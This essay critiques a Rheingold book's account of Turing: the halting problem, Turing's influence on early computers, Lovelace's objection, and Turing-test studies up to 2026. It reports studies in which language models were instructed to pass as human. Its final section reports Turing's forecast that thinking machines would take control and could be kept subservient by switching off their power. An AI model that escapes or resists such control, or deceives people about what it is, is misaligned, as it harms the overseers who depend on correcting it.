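Rheingold says Turing proved that there is no way of knowing whether programs other than the doubling machine will ever stop. This is too strong. People can often tell whether a program will stop, and the proof only rules out a single method that works for every program. Turing also did not present the proof in this form. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" does not appear in his 1936 paper, where the machines are meant to print the digits of a number for ever. They trace the self-referential argument to Stephen Kleene in 1952 and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis in 1958.

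Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) proves that no machine can pick out all the tables whose machines print digits for ever. If one could, it could be used to list those tables and build a new machine whose first digit differed from the first digit of the first machine listed, its second digit from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new machine would print digits for ever, so its table would have to be on the list, but its number would differ from the number printed by every machine listed.

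From this, Turing showed that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol. He also found a way to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A general test for provability would therefore solve the printing problem too, so no such test exists and the answer to Hilbert's question is no. The printing problem and the halting problem are easy to convert into each other, so Hamkins and Nenu think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit for the halting result.

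### Was the computer inevitable after 1936?

Rheingold concludes that the computer was "an inevitable engineering step once Turing explained computation". He goes further at the end of chapter two, writing that "The first modern computer was not a machine" but a system of symbols that Turing invented. But he also says that without the Second World War the computer might have arrived decades later. If so, Turing's paper may explain why such a machine was possible, but not why people built one in the 1940s.

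The historian Thomas Haigh (2014), in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, denies that Turing's paper guided the first computers. By the mid-1940s several inventors, often unaware of one another, had built automatic machines that took their instructions from punched tape. Konrad Zuse had one working in Berlin in 1941 and, by his own account, did not hear of Turing's paper until 1948. Haigh traces the modern computer to a report that von Neumann wrote in 1945 on the EDVAC, the planned successor to ENIAC. The report described a large electronic memory with numbered locations that held both data and instructions. Each instruction consisted of an operation followed by an address. Turing's paper had no numbered locations and no instructions of this form.

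Haigh also objects to treating the engineering as merely an application of the theory. The success of computer projects in the late 1940s depended largely on whether their builders could get a fast memory to work, using tubes of mercury or cathode ray tubes. Haigh thinks that without Turing's paper, von Neumann's report would have been the same, except perhaps for its notation for logic circuits. In his view, theorists made the paper a foundation of computer science in the 1950s, after the first computers were running.

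The best-known defenders of Turing's influence are the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. In *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, they argue that von Neumann learned of the universal machine while Turing was at Princeton between 1936 and 1938, and brought the idea to the ENIAC engineers. They quote the physicist Stanley Frankel, who recalled that von Neumann urged him to study Turing's paper in about 1943 or 1944 and "firmly emphasized" that the fundamental conception was Turing's. Von Neumann later gave the paper to his own engineers at Princeton, whose chief, Julian Bigelow, called Turing's machine "the germinal idea".

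Haigh complains that much of Copeland's evidence consists of recollections from long after the event. One example is Max Newman's claim that Turing wanted to build a universal machine as early as 1936. Newman taught the course that introduced Turing to Hilbert's problem and later ran the computing laboratory at Manchester, so he was well placed to know, but he made the claim long after 1936.

The evidence for von Neumann is earlier. In lectures he wrote in 1945, he described the universal machine clearly and with admiration, but he used it to explain what machines can compute in principle. His surviving papers on computer design from that time do not draw on it. He therefore knew Turing's paper and thought highly of it, but this does not show that he took his design from it.

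Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the stored-program idea. Copeland and Proudfoot call Turing's tape a limitless memory for data and instructions, so they credit him with the stored program. Haigh says that Turing's machine had no internal writable memory and read its instructions from that same tape. In a draft of his own computer design, Turing noted that the arrangement in the 1936 paper could not "be taken over as it stood". Moving along a tape square by square to reach data or instructions takes too long.

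*Less is more in the Fifties* (2017) warns that historians often treat the universal machine, the stored program and the EDVAC design as one concept. Rheingold's "explained computation" invites the same confusion. The historian Edgar Daylight, who posts online as egdaylight, agrees with Haigh and his co-author Mark Priestley that von Neumann did not learn how to design a computer from the universal machine. But he thinks a yes-or-no answer about its influence is too crude, because engineers and mathematicians don't write down everything they know.

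Wartime codebreaking does little to support Rheingold's account. Copeland and Proudfoot confirm that Colossus, the electronic machine at Bletchley Park, worked against the Lorenz cipher machine. Rheingold says it was built to break Enigma, which was the target of Turing's earlier Bombe. While Colossus was being built, Newman showed Turing's 1936 paper to Thomas Flowers, the engineer who designed the machine, but Flowers did not adopt its idea of storing instructions in memory.

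The link is clearest in Turing's design for a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). He designed it in 1945 for the National Physical Laboratory in London, after reading von Neumann's report, and borrowed some of the report's notation. In a 1947 lecture, he described machines like the ACE as "practical versions of the universal machine". Even with the theory, a detailed design and the support of a government laboratory, the ACE was difficult to build. The laboratory's managers stopped work on a small test version in 1947, and Turing left for Manchester, where Newman's laboratory ran the first stored-program electronic computer in June 1948. A reduced version of the ACE did not run a program until May 1950.

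## Whether machines can originate or think: Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In October 1950, five months after the reduced ACE ran its first program, the philosophy journal *Mind* published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing's case that machines might one day think. Turing (1950) answered nine objections to this idea and named the sixth after Lovelace.

Lovelace's objection rests on two premises: a machine does only what people know how to order it to do, and whatever it does on a person's orders originates with that person. If both are true, the machine originates nothing, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

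### What Lovelace wrote

Rheingold quotes two sentences from the start of Note G, in which Lovelace writes that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". He calls this her "argument against artificial intelligence" and says she speculated about whether more advanced machines could ever achieve intelligence. Note G contains no such speculation. It is about the Analytical Engine, and Lovelace says she wants to guard against exaggerated ideas of what that engine could do.

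Lovelace goes on to say that the engine can follow analysis but cannot anticipate new mathematical relations or truths. Its proper work, she writes, is "to assist us in making available what we are already acquainted with". Rheingold leaves this out, although few passages in the Notes come closer to his own idea of augmentation. Lovelace also thought the engine would benefit mathematics indirectly, because mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulas to suit it and would probably see their subject in a new light. She admitted that this was somewhat speculative. The engine would have prompted any resulting discovery, but the mathematician would have made it.

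In the passage as a whole, Lovelace describes the purpose of one engine. She says it lacks a power that a thinking machine would presumably need, but she gives no reason why every machine must lack it. In Note A, she says that as far as she knows nobody had ever proposed anything like the Analytical Engine, "any more than the idea of a thinking or of a reasoning machine". She evidently regarded a thinking machine as a separate idea and did not say whether one was possible.

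Neither premise of the objection is quite Lovelace's. Turing pointed out in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only". She says that the engine can do anything we know how to order, but not that it can do nothing else. The second premise does not appear in the passage, and she knew that people can order a procedure without knowing its result. In a letter to Babbage that *An Enchantress of Number?* quotes, she wanted the Bernoulli numbers as an example of what the engine could work out "without having been worked out by human head & hands first". In Note F she suggested inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted that this would be more than a philosophical amusement.

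### Turing's replies

Turing found the quotation in a 1949 book by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had added that it did not rule out electronic equipment that could think for itself or learn. Turing agreed, saying that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could do such things and was not obliged to claim that they could. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough speed and storage it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, then the engine could in principle have done so too. Turing thought this argument had probably not occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

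Rheingold writes that Turing said Lovelace might have changed her mind if she had seen, as he had, evidence that electronic equipment could learn in a primitive way. Turing claimed less. Hartree had treated machine learning as an open question, and the only experiments Turing mentions are his own, which he did not consider really successful. Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, thinks these experiments probably involved a machine that existed only on paper.

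Rheingold omits Turing's other replies to Lovelace, including one about surprise. Turing answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise by saying that machines often surprised him, mainly because he was careless in working out what they would do. Rice finds his examples "rather lame". The criticism has some merit, since a bus can also surprise someone who has misread the timetable. Turing expected critics to say that such surprises were no credit to the machine. He replied only that finding anything surprising takes a creative mental act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

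Turing was more persuasive about why people think machines cannot surprise us. He said that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps everything that follows from it. If so, working out the consequences would add nothing. But a student who has just learned Euclid's axioms does not yet know Pythagoras's theorem, and whoever first proved it deserves credit even though the axioms already implied it. This is an argument against the second premise, because the person who gives an order may not know what will follow from it. Turing also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher. If a programmer deserves the credit for everything a machine does, teachers have a similar claim on their pupils' work.

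Turing's last reply was that machines could learn. He thought that playing his imitation game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. He therefore suggested writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal less likely. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine, so Turing thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

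An obvious objection is that somebody also programmed the machine to learn, and Turing accepted this. Rheingold himself says that the trial-and-error techniques "had been preprogrammed". In Turing's account, the machine's basic rules never change, because they must cover everything that could happen to it. Learning changes other rules, which are valid only for a time. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The first premise is therefore true in a weak form, since everything the machine does follows from its program and its experience. The second premise still fails, because the programmer may be unable to work out what the machine will learn from that experience.

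### Results, truths and goals

People who disagree about Lovelace's objection often mean different things by "originate". They may mean producing a result that nobody foresaw, discovering a new truth, or pursuing a goal of one's own.

In a 1951 BBC talk, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Whether the result is interesting matters more than whether it was anticipated, because machines easily produce unforeseen results. Lovelace's Bernoulli program would have done so as soon as it went beyond the numbers that people had already calculated. Turing wrote a short program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its results, but nobody would call that program creative.

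New truths are a harder case. A Bernoulli number that nobody has calculated is a new truth of a kind, but Lovelace's equation already determined it. When she denied that the engine could anticipate "analytical relations", she probably meant something more like finding the equation. Learning programs come closer to doing that. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who had programmed it, so it must have learned something about the game that its programmer could not have told it.

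Mathematical proof is a clearer case. In 1996 a program by William McCune, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, which says that a certain short list of axioms is enough to define Boolean algebra. Mathematicians had been trying to settle it since the 1930s. McCune gave the program the axioms and a way of searching for a proof, but he did not know the proof. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. Lovelace may well have been right about the Analytical Engine as she understood it, but machines can discover mathematical truths their makers did not know.

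The objection is most convincing when applied to goals. The Bernoulli program had none, Samuel decided that his program should try to win at draughts, and McCune chose the conjecture. Samuel argued in 1960 that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Turing's child machine would also have depended on its teacher's approval, since he described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher. But people don't choose all their goals from scratch either, and Lovelace's passage is about relations and truths, so an objection about goals is different from hers.

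Rice discusses the objection in relation to ChatGPT in a postscript to his 2024 article. He describes a "Lovelace test", which a computer passes if it creates something original in a way that no programmer could explain. He had ChatGPT write two limericks about Lovelace, wrote a third himself, and found all three equally terrible. He concluded that ChatGPT had failed the test because it "only did exactly what it was instructed to do".

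This does not follow from the test as he states it, which depends on whether anyone can explain how the machine produced the work. A poet who writes a limerick on request is also following an instruction. If the test is whether a programmer could explain in detail why ChatGPT chose each word, ChatGPT might pass even with a bad limerick, which suggests that the test is too easy. Rice calls his experiment "very unscientific", and it provides little evidence about what AI can do now.

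### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends both of them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in his paper, the machine competes against a man instead of a woman.

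Rheingold describes the game between the man and the woman, then says that a machine replaces one player and the interrogator must tell it from the human being. Most people understand the Turing test this way, but this version leaves out the comparison between the two games. Hodges regards the first game as a distraction, noting in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that a man who wins it has not proved that he is a woman, whereas Turing wanted to say that imitating intelligence is as good as having it. Copeland thinks the purpose of the first game is to set the score that the machine has to match.

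Rheingold notes that in Turing's sample conversation, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds, and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing later explains that a machine might make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

Rheingold accurately calls the game a criterion for intelligence. Copeland points out that Turing never offered it as a definition. A machine might lose because it thinks very differently from us, so winning is not necessary for thinking, though Copeland believes it may be sufficient. In 1956 Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy objected that a machine could win without thinking, by looking up its replies in a list of every possible conversation. Copeland answers that no real machine could store or search such an enormous list, and that Turing needed his test to work only in the real world.

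The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised another objection in 1949. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of what it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the machine defends its choice of words in a sonnet. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss its answers as an easy contrivance. He also observed that we cannot directly check whether other people think, and politely assume that they do. Turing's reply is a reasonable answer to doubts that the machine understands poetry, but it does not show that the machine feels anything. Turing acknowledged that consciousness was somewhat mysterious.

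### Turing's forecast and recent tests

Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast, not the standard for passing. Turing also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

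The first forecast was about a quarter of a century early. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that a language model had passed a three-player version of the test, and published the work in a journal in May 2026. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden participants at once. Undergraduates and paid online volunteers played 1,023 five-minute games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and in about 36 per cent without those instructions.

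Even 36 per cent satisfies Turing's forecast, because the judges were then right only 64 per cent of the time. The forecast was not very demanding. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, came within a few points of meeting it by fooling the judges in 23 per cent of its games. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes and included the newer GPT-5, judges took that model for the human 59.3 per cent of the time, only slightly more than chance.

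Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has far less training text than English. Their 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 with no time limit, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model had written its own instructions for passing as human, and the researchers told it roughly how long to make each answer so that it would match the human player's. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

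The researchers counted this as a pass because the result did not differ significantly from chance. But with so few games, judges who could spot the machine 60 per cent of the time might easily have produced the same result. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two because they underestimated how well a machine could write it.

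Machines did much worse when people could hear them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, listeners judged the best system's English responses to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for real speakers. Turing had players type their answers to keep their voices from counting, so this result is not a failure of his test.

Passing Turing's test shows that a machine can hold a conversation that people cannot reliably tell from a human one, which many of Turing's opponents thought impossible. It is weaker evidence that the machine thinks. Instructions to adopt a persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its knowledge, so the score depends heavily on social style. Segersven and Henttonen accordingly treat the game as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular culture. None of these researchers ran Turing's game between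 a man and a woman for comparison. Passing also does not answer Lovelace's objection, because a machine can chat convincingly without discovering anything.

Turing's forecast about language has fared less well. People do now speak of machines thinking, but others still contradict them, including Rheingold in 2024.

### Machines taking control

Rheingold leaves out what Turing said about the consequences of machines thinking. In the 1950 paper, Turing joked that people who found the idea of thinking machines too dreadful to believe needed consolation more than refutation. A year later, in a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, a heretical theory*, he said that once machines began to think they would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In his BBC talk the same year, he imagined people keeping such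 machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but thought that we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Machines that might escape their users' control are very different from the mental lever that Rheingold says the patriarchs were trying to build.
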